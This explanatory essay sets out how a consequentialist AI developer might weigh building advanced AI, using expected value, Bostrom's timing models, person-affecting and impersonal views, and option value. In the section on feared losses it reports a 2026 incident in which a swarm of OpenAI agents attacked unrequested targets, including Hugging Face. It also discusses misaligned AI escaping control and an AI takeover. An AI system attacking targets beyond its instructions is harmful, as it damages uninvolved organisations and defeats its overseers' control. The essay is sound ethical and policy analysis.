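# How a consequentialist should decide whether to build advanced AI

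## The decision and what consequentialism asks of it

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong according to how good its outcomes are compared with those of the alternatives. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, that pain is the only thing bad in itself, and that everyone's pleasure and pain count equally. A consequentialist can reject all three claims and may, for example, count knowledge, freedom or friendship as goods alongside happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic theory into eleven claims, most of them logically independent, and treats only one as clearly essential, the claim that rightness depends on consequences alone.

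Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. Some of their leaders expect it to do enormous good but have also said publicly that it could end in disaster for everyone. A consequentialist running such a company has to decide whether to build it at all and, if so, how fast and on what conditions. For a consequentialist, some familiar reasons carry no weight apart from their consequences. If the company promised its investors that it would build, for example, the promise matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it.

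An act's consequences depend on what would have happened otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they include the act itself and whatever else happens if one does it rather than the alternatives. So if a developer declines to build advanced AI and a rival causes the same disaster a month later than the developer would have, the refusal has delayed the disaster by a month.

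### Acting on the evidence

The developer must choose before anyone knows how things will turn out, and consequentialists disagree about whether an act is right because of its actual consequences or those the agent could reasonably expect. The Stanford entry gives the example of Alice, who buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who then dies when the bus has a freak accident. Alice acted rightly if reasonably expected consequences are what matter, but wrongly if actual consequences are. Some utilitarians accept that she acted wrongly but add that she deserves no blame.

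Expected value turns the weighing of possible outcomes into arithmetic. One lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each p is the probability of an outcome, each v is its value, and the probabilities sum to one. In Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism*, a doctor named Bob must choose between two procedures. The first causes ten minutes of pain for certain. The second has a 90% chance of causing no pain and a 10% chance of causing twenty minutes of pain, so its expected pain is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes. Bob should choose the second, and his choice is correct even if his patient ends up in pain for twenty minutes.

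The best act on the evidence can even be one that you know will not turn out best. Frank Jackson devised a case, which Fred Feldman borrows, of a doctor choosing among three treatments for a patient. In Jackson's version, one treatment relieves the illness without curing it. Of the other two, one cures the patient completely and one kills, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If relief is worth 80, a cure 100 and death 0, each of these two treatments has an expected value of 50. The doctor should therefore choose relief, despite knowing that one of the other treatments would do better. By the same reasoning, it may later turn out that a developer who waited could have built advanced AI safely all along, but waiting would still have been right on the evidence.

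Utilitarians often appeal to expected value when critics object that nobody can apply their theory because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act. Feldman doubts that this helps, and his doubt has force for advanced AI because no one has a full list of the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most consequentialists offer their principle as a standard of right action and leave open how people should make decisions. Similarly, an investor who wants the highest total return may do better by buying an index fund than by picking stocks. For a developer, then, an expected value calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions most affect the choice, and whether the developer should act on its own figures is a separate question.

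### The hopes and the fears

Definitions of the technology vary. Sharpe (2025), who argues for abstaining in *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI): it matches the smartest humans in essentially all domains, acts on its own for more than a month, runs at least five times as fast as people, copies easily and costs less than human labour. "Superintelligence" usually means something further off. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use it for general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities, and they think early versions might quickly build better ones. The definition of advanced AI should therefore include the ability to do AI research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, already attributes a sharp acceleration since the summer of 2026 mainly to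 AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died only a few years before a cure for his disease arrived. Bostrom and colleagues describe machines that could do almost all human labour, growth rates several orders of magnitude higher, and perhaps technology advanced enough that ageing no longer limits the human lifespan. Timing matters a great deal to people alive today, who benefit only if the technology arrives in their lifetimes. These benefits are all forecasts, and Amodei's company sells AI. Sharpe suspects that narrower systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, could deliver much of the benefit without the danger. If so, forgoing advanced AI would mean giving up less than its advocates suppose.

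The feared losses include existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. An AI system with aims its makers never intended might escape their control. Someone might use one to engineer a pathogen, or rival armies might hand decisions to systems they do not trust because the other side has done so. Bostrom and colleagues add that AI might help someone discover a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he extrapolates that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

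Philosophers dispute the definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether it should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. An event can cause one loss without the other. Suppose a tyranny takes over the world and has one chance in a thousand of ever falling. Humanity has kept its potential, because a good future remains possible, but nearly all the expected value is gone. Someone who decides by expected value has reason to fear this tyranny almost as much as one that could never fall.

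Nobody knows well how likely any of this is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In October 2023, Amodei, as quoted by Sharpe, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at perhaps 10% to 25%. He also dislikes treating AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology, so "how" matters as well as "whether". He has a point, but building with a given set of methods on a given date still carries some chance of disaster, which better methods or a later date may change.

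### Six courses of action

A developer can choose not to build advanced AI, either for good or until it knows much more. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats whether to build AGI at all as logically prior to how to make it safe. It shifts the burden of proof towards those who would build AGI, but does not call for a ban. At the other extreme, a developer can build at full speed. Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* describes effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement whose adherents regard AGI as inevitable. It also describes a more common line of thought inside the laboratories, that if they don't build AGI, someone less responsible will.

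A developer can build more slowly, so that safety work keeps pace with its systems' abilities. Amodei now recommends this, and Anthropic took a small step in this direction when it delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Alternatively, a developer can build up to a threshold and stop there until it has shown that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of such thresholds and an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It also says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. A developer that only slows down still reaches advanced AI eventually, whereas one that stops at a threshold may stay there permanently if it can never show that its safeguards are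 sufficient.

Another option is to work inside an existing developer and try to make its product safer. This is mostly a choice for individuals, but a whole company could merge its project into a rival's. Amodei writes that he once questioned whether to work in the field at all. He eventually helped found Anthropic, on the theory that a careful company at the frontier can lead others to adopt better practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a company also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. Anyone who joins a developer to improve it has to weigh both effects.

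The last course is to seek an agreement under which everyone holds back. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026. These endorsements are not binding, but an agreement can rest on self-interest as well as goodwill. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. A developer can combine several of these courses, for example by slowing down while it negotiates.

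Choosing among them differs from an ordinary risky investment in two ways. First, some of the outcomes can't be undone, and after an extinction no one would be left to learn from the mistake. Second, a developer that waits this year can often still build next year, which gives waiting an option value. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* appeals here to the precautionary principle, which in its strongest form holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against serious or irreversible harm. To adopt this principle, a consequentialist has to show that caution leads to better expected outcomes, even after counting the irreversible losses from waiting, such as deaths from disease that advanced AI might have prevented.

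The result also depends on what others do. OpenAI complains that it has to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. If one developer abstains, a rival may build advanced AI in its place, a problem philosophers call replaceability. The rival's decision may in turn depend on what it expects the developer to do.

### An example with invented numbers

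Suppose a company, the example developer, could build advanced AI now, and so could a single rival. The figures below are invented, and chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Value of a safe transition to advanced AI | 100 |
| Value of holding at the present, without advanced AI | 60 |
| Value of an existential catastrophe | 0 |
| Chance of catastrophe if the example developer builds first | 15% |
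| Chance of catastrophe if the rival builds first | 30% |

If the example developer builds now and gets there first, a safe transition has a probability of 85%, and so:

EV(build now) = 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 = 85

That is 25 more than the value of holding at the present, and on this comparison alone the developer should build.

That conclusion depends mostly on rating the present at 60, since the 0 and the 100 only fix the ends of the scale. A rating of 60 means that the present is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a safe transition and a 40% chance of catastrophe, so building beats holding at any risk below 40%. Many people would refuse that gamble at far better odds. Someone who rated the present at 90 would accept a risk of no more than 10%, and the same 85 would then be a reason not to build.

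Nor is 60 what the developer gets by abstaining. It is the value of a world in which nobody builds, and one company cannot bring that world about alone. The 15%, for its part, is the risk of building now with today's methods, which another year of work on safety might reduce. A consequentialist therefore has a good deal to settle before she relies on the 85:

1. Whose good do the values measure: only that of people who exist already, or also that of everyone who might live later?
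2. What is it worth to keep the choice open while there is still something to learn?
3. Which futures does each course close, and who would make the choice later if the developer does not make it now?
4. How long should the developer wait, and how much risk should it accept in the end?
5. Would someone else build advanced AI anyway?
6. Does it make sense to hold back when rivals may not?
7. Can the developer rely on its own restraint later, when it is closer to success and has more to lose by stopping?
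8. Which rules should it keep even when its own estimate favours breaking them?

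## Deciding whose good counts

Two consequentialists can agree about every probability and still disagree about what to do, because they count different people. Someone who takes the impersonal view counts the good of all possible future beings, including those whose existence depends on our choice. For them, human extinction means the loss of every later generation, and getting advanced AI a few decades late hardly matters. Someone who takes a person-affecting view counts only people who exist already or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction then means about eight billion early deaths, and a few decades' delay means that many of the same people die anyway before better medicine arrives.

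### Everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much we lose, on the impersonal view, by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could support 10¹⁰ people around each, or 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, we lose 10²³ possible lives for each century we delay settling the supercluster, or more than 10¹³ a second. His estimate for minds simulated on computers powered by the stars is much higher, at 10³⁸ lives a century. Both estimates assume that these lives would be worth living.

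Bostrom thinks a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years while our choices can delay colonisation only by years or decades. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout. A delay of 10 million years would then reduce the future's value by 1%, and so, in expectation, would one extra percentage point of existential risk. It is therefore worth waiting up to 10 million years to lower the risk by one point, and longer if the future lasts for several billion years.

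In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom shortens the utilitarian principle of maximising expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!" He defines existential risk by the fate of all intelligent life that began on Earth, rather than of humanity alone. He argues that a utilitarian should maximise the probability that space colonisation eventually happens. A permanent ban on advanced AI could break this rule as badly as extinction would, if humanity could never realise its potential without the technology.

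The argument also works for non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided that they don't count one person's good for less because many others exist or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks it can still hold if the future is discounted somewhat, but the rate matters a great deal. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of one year instead of 10 million. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because a person's pain is just as bad if it happens in a later century.

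A developer who followed this rule would accept almost any delay that lowered the total risk. But if ten more years of safety work cut the risk from AI by two percentage points and added three points of risk from war or engineered pathogens, the developer would build now.

### Everyone alive today

Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would reason differently. This view gives little weight to future people, because any large choice changes who meets whom and which children are conceived, and so makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each living person's life, a harm comparable in scale to poverty and disease. Bostrom added that some people already alive might survive to enjoy an enormously better future, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary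 breakthroughs below 1%. If so, a person-affecting utilitarian has to care about speed as well as safety, since people who die before the breakthroughs will not benefit from them.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom took up this view at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence not to Russian roulette, as opponents often do, but to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing.

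His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that chance every year would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

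(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

The average living person can expect more years of life if we launch advanced AI immediately than if we never launch it, unless the risk of extinction is above about 97%.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before a launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life expectancy is 1 divided by the yearly chance of death, so the expected value of the remaining life is q₀/m₀ without a launch and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with one. Launching does better when:

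x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the highest acceptable risk for two lifespans and three levels of quality.

| Years of life left after a safe launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the present 40 and left the quality of life unchanged, the limit would fall to a third. Most of the 97% therefore comes from assuming that people would live 35 times as long. Much of the rest of the table also depends on assuming that their lives would be better.

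The limit also depends on how long people could live without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine, or the narrower AI systems that Sharpe prefers, raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the limit would be 1 − 200/1,400, or about 86%. Bostrom accepts that such an advance would make it reasonable to wait longer.

### Risk aversion and the worst off

Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. Bostrom allows for this by assuming diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further year of life adds less value than the one before. He uses a standard utility function from economics:

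u(Y) = Y^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here Y is the number of years, adjusted for their quality and timing, and γ measures how fast the value of each extra year declines. Studies in health economics suggest a γ of about 0.26. At that value, if both lifespans are certain, 1,400 years are only about 14 times as good as 40, so the highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls from 97% to about 93%. In his fuller models, where the launch date can vary, the same γ changes the best choice in some cases from launching immediately to waiting up to about four years.

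That is a small change, but someone could be far more cautious. If she thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40, she would accept a risk of no more than 50%. This isn't obviously confused, because she may want above all to finish her life's work and see her children grow up, and 40 years may be enough for most of that.

Bostrom thinks prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, favours an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right, and many of the old and ill won't live until the odds improve. He reckons that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

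The choice of launch date depends heavily on who counts as badly off. Some people think that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It implies that the young have most to lose from a failed launch, because they have not yet had their seventy years, so giving them priority favours a much later date. Bostrom rejects this view, suspecting that extra years seem worthless mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, which he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

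A prioritarian could still resist Bostrom's conclusion without accepting the full cup. He decides who is badly off by how people would fare if nobody launched superintelligence, but a prioritarian could instead judge by how badly off people end up. By that measure, a child who dies at five in a failed launch is far worse off than someone who dies of heart failure at eighty, so the prioritarian should give the child's loss extra weight.

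### Objections to counting only the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside the impersonal view for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, including infinite ethics, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and the moral status of digital minds. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also warns, in a note at the start of the online version, that working out which date would be best overall requires weighing important factors he has not covered.

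In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom's choice to count only existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that if anyone objects to the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can answer that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Haggstrom thinks a researcher is responsible for what he publishes now and what he puts off until later, especially if a disaster might happen before the later work appears. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

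Bostrom told his online critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse overall. He thinks it might form part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study a complicated ethics one part at a time. Philosophers normally work this way, and he had earlier done the same for the impersonal view. But a developer has to weigh everything that matters when it decides what to do, so it cannot take the 97% figure as advice.

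Another objection is that the model misdescribes even the people it counts. Haggstrom suspects that an average person, asked what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would call the question crazy rather than accept even 1%. Readers who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that, besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

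Bostrom replies that caring about grandchildren is a reason to wait and caring about elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better. He says the wish that the world should not end belongs in the separate study of existential risk that he has put off. The critics have the stronger argument on this last point. If living people care whether humanity continues, extinction would frustrate something they want, and even a person-affecting consequentialist who gives weight to people's wishes has to count that.

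How much difference this makes depends on how much they care. Suppose the average person thinks the end of humanity as bad as losing L years of their own life, in addition to dying. Launching then does better when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × L > 40

x < 1,360/(1,400 + L)

With L at 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk falls to 49%. Lowering it to 10% would require an L of about 12,200 years, or 140 years if superintelligence added only 20 years of life. L can also represent outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, which the simple model also ignores.

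The evidence on how much people care about future generations is mixed. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and governments borrow heavily at the expense of later taxpayers. When Schubert and colleagues asked people about human extinction in the plainest terms, participants did not find it uniquely bad. But governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and most politicians would be troubled by a future in which everyone lived happily but no more children were born. People may care a good deal about humanity continuing without caring about distant generations as much as about themselves.

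Some critics test the person-affecting view by applying it to the past. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, a launch is worthwhile on this view when its chance of success is better than 1 in 35. An earlier generation that followed the same rule would have risked all of later history, including everyone now alive, at similar odds whenever someone offered a plausible route to very long life. A person-affecting consequentialist can reply that if the gamble had failed, those later people would never have existed, so they could not have been wronged. Many people consider that reply a good reason to reject the view.

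Perhaps the most uncomfortable objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says x could be the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the simple model would rate it the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would find such a launch monstrous, even if a fair lottery chose the survivors. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble on extinction is worse, because the certain launch leaves about 240 million people who can have descendants.

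Bostrom replies that the model shows only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He built the later models because this one leaves out distribution and diminishing marginal utility. He also suggests that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery leaves the survivors far better off than the dead, which matters to egalitarians. A consequentialist can't give much weight to the difference between killing people and letting deaths happen, and a developer that launches a system is doing more than letting technology advance. A consequentialist who values equality for its own sake can accept the point about equality, but equality would have to outweigh the existence of every later generation, and few egalitarians value it that highly.

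### If AI systems count too

Whether the impersonal view favours delay may depend on the moral status of AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but AI systems that killed or permanently overpowered humanity might build one. If those systems had experiences or preferences that matter morally, a utilitarian who gives no weight to species should count their good just as she counts ours.

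This leads to a utilitarian argument against the usual case for delay. Advocates of delay often begin with Bostrom's claim that a small reduction in existential risk outweighs a long wait, and add that waiting makes an AI takeover less likely. But if the AI systems that took over lived lives as good as ours would have been, most of the future's value would survive. The takeover would not clearly be an existential catastrophe, since these systems would themselves be intelligent life that began on Earth. The people alive at the time would die, though every generation dies and leaves the world to others anyway. The human species would also end, but an impartial utilitarian does not value the survival of a species for its own sake.

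The remaining question would then be what is best for living people, who have much to gain from speed. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, but 68 million people whom AI-assisted medicine could have saved would die in each year of the pause. In total, 680 million people would die, about 8.3% of everyone alive, while each person's risk of being killed by AI would fall by only one percentage point. For a pause to save as many living people as it lets die, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for every year it lasts. This calculation favors building AI sooner, because it assumes that the new medicine would save all those people from the day the pause would have begun.

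Even if this argument is right, there could be a utilitarian case for delay. The AI systems might not be conscious, might fill the future with suffering, or might care less than humans do about anyone's welfare. The complaint is that advocates of delay seldom give evidence for any of this, and that without evidence one could just as easily suppose that AI successors would do better than us as that they would do worse.

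Critics reply that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because we know that humans have experiences that matter but don't know whether AI systems do. Some critics also reject the idea of a neutral standpoint from which to compare the two civilisations. They judge the future by their own values, and they expect their descendants to share far more of those values than AI systems would, because descendants inherit their genes and culture. A defender of AI successors can answer that these systems would also inherit something from us, since developers train them largely on human writing. That is a fair point, but a system could learn to predict what people write without coming to care about the same things.

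Even if we grant that AI successors might matter morally, it takes a remarkable coincidence to make the impersonal case for delay disappear. Let r be the expected value of the civilisation that AI systems would build, divided by that of the human one it would replace. A takeover then loses 1 − r of the future's value. On the assumptions that made a percentage point of extinction risk worth 10 million years of delay, a percentage point of takeover risk is worth:

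(1 − r) × 10 million years

If the AI civilisation would be 90% as good as ours (r = 0.9), the figure is still a million years. At 99.9% it is 10,000 years. The interests of living people would decide the question only if r were almost exactly 1, and ignorance about AI gives no reason to expect that. If r were above 1, an impersonal utilitarian ought to welcome the takeover, apart from the harm to those it killed. Many people would take that as evidence against impartial utilitarianism. Those who remain utilitarians need an estimate of r, and nobody has a good one.

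### Deciding while unsure

The example developer's rating of 60 for the present depends heavily on whose good it measures.

| Whose good counts | Rating of the present | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Living people, if a safe transition gives them 1,400 years | 2.9 | 97.1% |
| Living people, if it gives them 60 years | 66.7 | 33.3% |
| All possible people, if a safe transition is sure to follow within a century | almost 100 | almost 0% |
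| All possible people, if advanced AI never comes and humanity needs it to reach its potential | almost 0 | almost 100% |

Building now has an expected value of 85 in every row because it carries a 15% risk. Only someone who counts all possible people and expects a safe transition later should refuse to build.

A developer that is unsure which view is right, but acts only on the one it finds more likely, gives the other view no weight. If it were 51% confident in the impersonal view, it would ignore the special claims of people who are dying now, despite thinking those claims nearly as likely as not to be decisive.

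Another method is to treat moral views like uncertain facts, multiplying the value of an act on each view by one's confidence in that view and adding up the results. This requires a common unit of value, which is hard to find. If the unit is a year of life, eight billion living people with 1,400 years each have about 10¹³ years at stake, while a future population of 10²³ lasting a billion years has 10³². Even a developer that gave the impersonal view one chance in a billion would then follow it almost regardless of what it thought about the living. Many philosophers consider it a flaw in the method that a view one almost entirely rejects can determine the choice.

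One way round this is to give every view the same scale, as the table does, so that no view gains influence merely by claiming that more is at stake. Suppose the developer gives 41% of its confidence to the person-affecting view with 1,400 years and 59% to the impersonal view with a safe transition to follow. Its rating of the present is then:

0.41 × 2.9 + 0.59 × 100 ≈ 60

The original 60 can therefore serve as a compromise between the two views, and the developer keeps it. On this compromise, building now still beats holding, and would until the developer's confidence in the impersonal view passed about 85%. But putting the two views on equal scales is a choice, and an impersonal consequentialist can fairly object that this obscures how much larger the future is than the present.

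In his replies to critics, Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament", a method that avoids adding up values. The developer imagines a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to the developer's confidence in it, and asks what the members would agree on. Members representing the impersonal view care little about a decade's delay but a great deal about a percentage point of risk. Members representing the living care about both, and most urgently about people who will die soon. They could all agree to delay while the risk is falling quickly, and meanwhile to spend heavily on medical research and on narrower AI tools that don't carry the same danger. Bostrom says progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile for living people. The members representing the impersonal view would accept that wait only if it still left a safe transition possible.

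## What it is worth to keep the choice open

A developer that builds advanced AI this year can't undo that decision next year, but one that waits can usually still build it. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value", an idea they worked out in the 1970s for decisions about land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a stretch of wilderness if nobody knows how much people will value it in the future. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

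For generations, cost-benefit analysts handled such cases by replacing each uncertain benefit with its average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he did so himself. Henry proved that this method leads people to make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Suppose the road looks slightly more valuable than the forest on average, so the method favours felling the trees now. In ten years people may value the forest far more than the road, and a planner who left the trees standing can still keep them.

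Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. One of their models, which Fisher summarises, concerns a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. The factory costs 1,000 to build, a widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 permanently, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, the income from building now is worth 1,100 on average, for a profit of 100. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price has risen, for a profit of 650, and will otherwise lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth about 295 on average after discounting for the year's delay, nearly three times as much as building now.

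Waiting has option value when the act is hard to undo and the developer will learn something in the meantime and can still act on what it learns. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, list similar conditions for firms: uncertain profits, costs that the firm can't recover, and a chance to delay. Fisher points out that learning and the freedom to postpone have no option value without each other. A developer that waits a year gains no option value if it runs no tests, or if it would launch whatever the results.

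Dixit and Pindyck trace the value of waiting to the ability to invest later. Irreversibility, which people who appeal to option value often stress, matters because it removes an advantage of acting now, the chance to pull out if things go badly. A company that can withdraw a faulty chatbot has less reason to delay its launch, but nobody could withdraw an AI system after an existential catastrophe.

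### The two-period formula

Suppose the developer can build now, or hold now and choose again later. Let θ stand for the facts it doesn't yet know, such as whether its design is safe. B(θ) is the value of building later if the facts are θ, and H(θ) is the value of continuing to hold. E stands for expected value. If the developer learns θ before it chooses again, it can take the better act in each case. If it learns nothing, it has to take whichever act is better on average. The difference is the option value:

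OV = E[max(B(θ), H(θ))] − max(E[B(θ)], E[H(θ)])

Fisher showed that Dixit and Pindyck had arrived at the same expression for the value of keeping a choice open as the environmental economists. This value is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them and do what she would have done anyway. It is zero if nothing she could learn would change her choice.

A positive option value doesn't by itself justify waiting, because waiting also has drawbacks. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made this point against the economist Freeman, who had confused option value with the net benefit of preserving land. That net benefit can be negative even when option value is positive. Arrow and Fisher had written that an irreversible act may still be the right one. If building now looks better on present evidence, the developer should wait only if the option value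 exceeds building's apparent advantage.

### A test before building

Read the example developer's 15% as the chance that its design is unsafe and would cause a catastrophe. For now, leave out the rival, which might build first in the meantime. The developer can build now for 85, or wait and test the design at a cost of 2, which covers the test and everything lost through the delay. Suppose the test is perfect. If the design passes, the developer builds it and gets 100. If the design fails, the developer holds at 60 instead of getting 0:

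EV(wait and test) = 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 60 − 2 = 92

Waiting beats building now by 7. The option value is 94 − 85 = 9, and the delay uses up 2 of it.

No real test is perfect. If the test catches an unsafe design with probability q and never fails a safe one:

EV(wait and test) = 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × q × 60 − 2 = 83 + 9q

Waiting is worth more than the 85 from building now if q, the chance that the test catches an unsafe design, exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. A test that missed three out of four unsafe designs would still be barely worth waiting for. False alarms reduce the value of waiting, because the developer gets 60 by holding off when it could have had 100 by building. If the test caught every unsafe design but also failed 10% of safe ones, waiting would be worth 3.4 less, or 88.6. If it failed more than about 21% of safe designs, the developer would do better to build now.

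The case for waiting also depends on what the developer falls back on if the design fails. Its rating of 60 was a compromise between moral views. Someone who counts only living people, and compares 40 more years of life with 1,400, rates never building at about 3. For her:

EV(wait and test) = 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 3 − 2 ≈ 83.5

She should build now, which has a value of 85. Catching an unsafe design gains her very little, because she values a world without advanced AI at only 3.

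This assumes that a failed test means never building, but engineers might find and repair the fault. A perfect test that lowers her prospects by 2 is still worth running if a failed design leaves her with prospects worth more than 2/0.15, or about 13.3. Ignoring the time a repair takes, an 11% chance of a successful one is enough. So even someone who counts only people alive today should test first if engineers can fix one faulty design in nine.

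### What waiting loses for good

Waiting to build advanced AI can cause irreversible losses, so it is only half true that we can always build later but can never unbuild, as advocates of a pause sometimes say. About 62 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would have saved some of them, building it later can't make up that loss. The OECD notes that a policy's costs may be irreversible as well as its benefits. It mentions fishing fleets, a common example of equipment that owners can't readily convert to another use.

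Deaths during a delay are permanent, but they belong in the loss from waiting, which is 2 in the example. Option value is the value of being able to choose again. After a year's delay the developer can usually still build, but after a catastrophe it has no choices left. It therefore makes sense to credit waiting for keeping the choice open, provided the deaths are also counted.

Waiting can close off choices too. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that a delay may lose the opportunity itself as well as some of the benefit. A developer's best researchers might leave, or a government willing to supervise the launch might lose office. Dixit and Pindyck model a case in which investing costs more each year because other firms use up the land or mineral reserves. If the cost rises fast enough, the option to invest later is worth nothing, and the firm has to choose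 between investing now and never investing.

Suppose that the example developer might permanently lose its ability to build if it waits. It would then be left with 60 instead of an expected 94. With a perfect test and a cost of 2, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing that ability is below 7/34, or about 21%.

Another objection is that option value would justify delaying any large change, since every large change is hard to reverse. It might have justified putting off the industrial revolution in 1760, for example. But people then would have learned little they could use by waiting, because they had little means of studying an industrial society in advance or of acting together on what they found. An AI developer can at least test its design, though it is uncertain how much it can learn without building advanced AI.

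### Learning in the laboratory and learning by use

Economists have studied the similar problem of how quickly to adopt a technology while people are still learning whether it is harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy that can switch, industry by industry, to a faster-growing technology that may bring a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks. If the disaster comes, some of the industries using the technology can't switch back. In the model, a risk-neutral planner maximises expected output minus damage.

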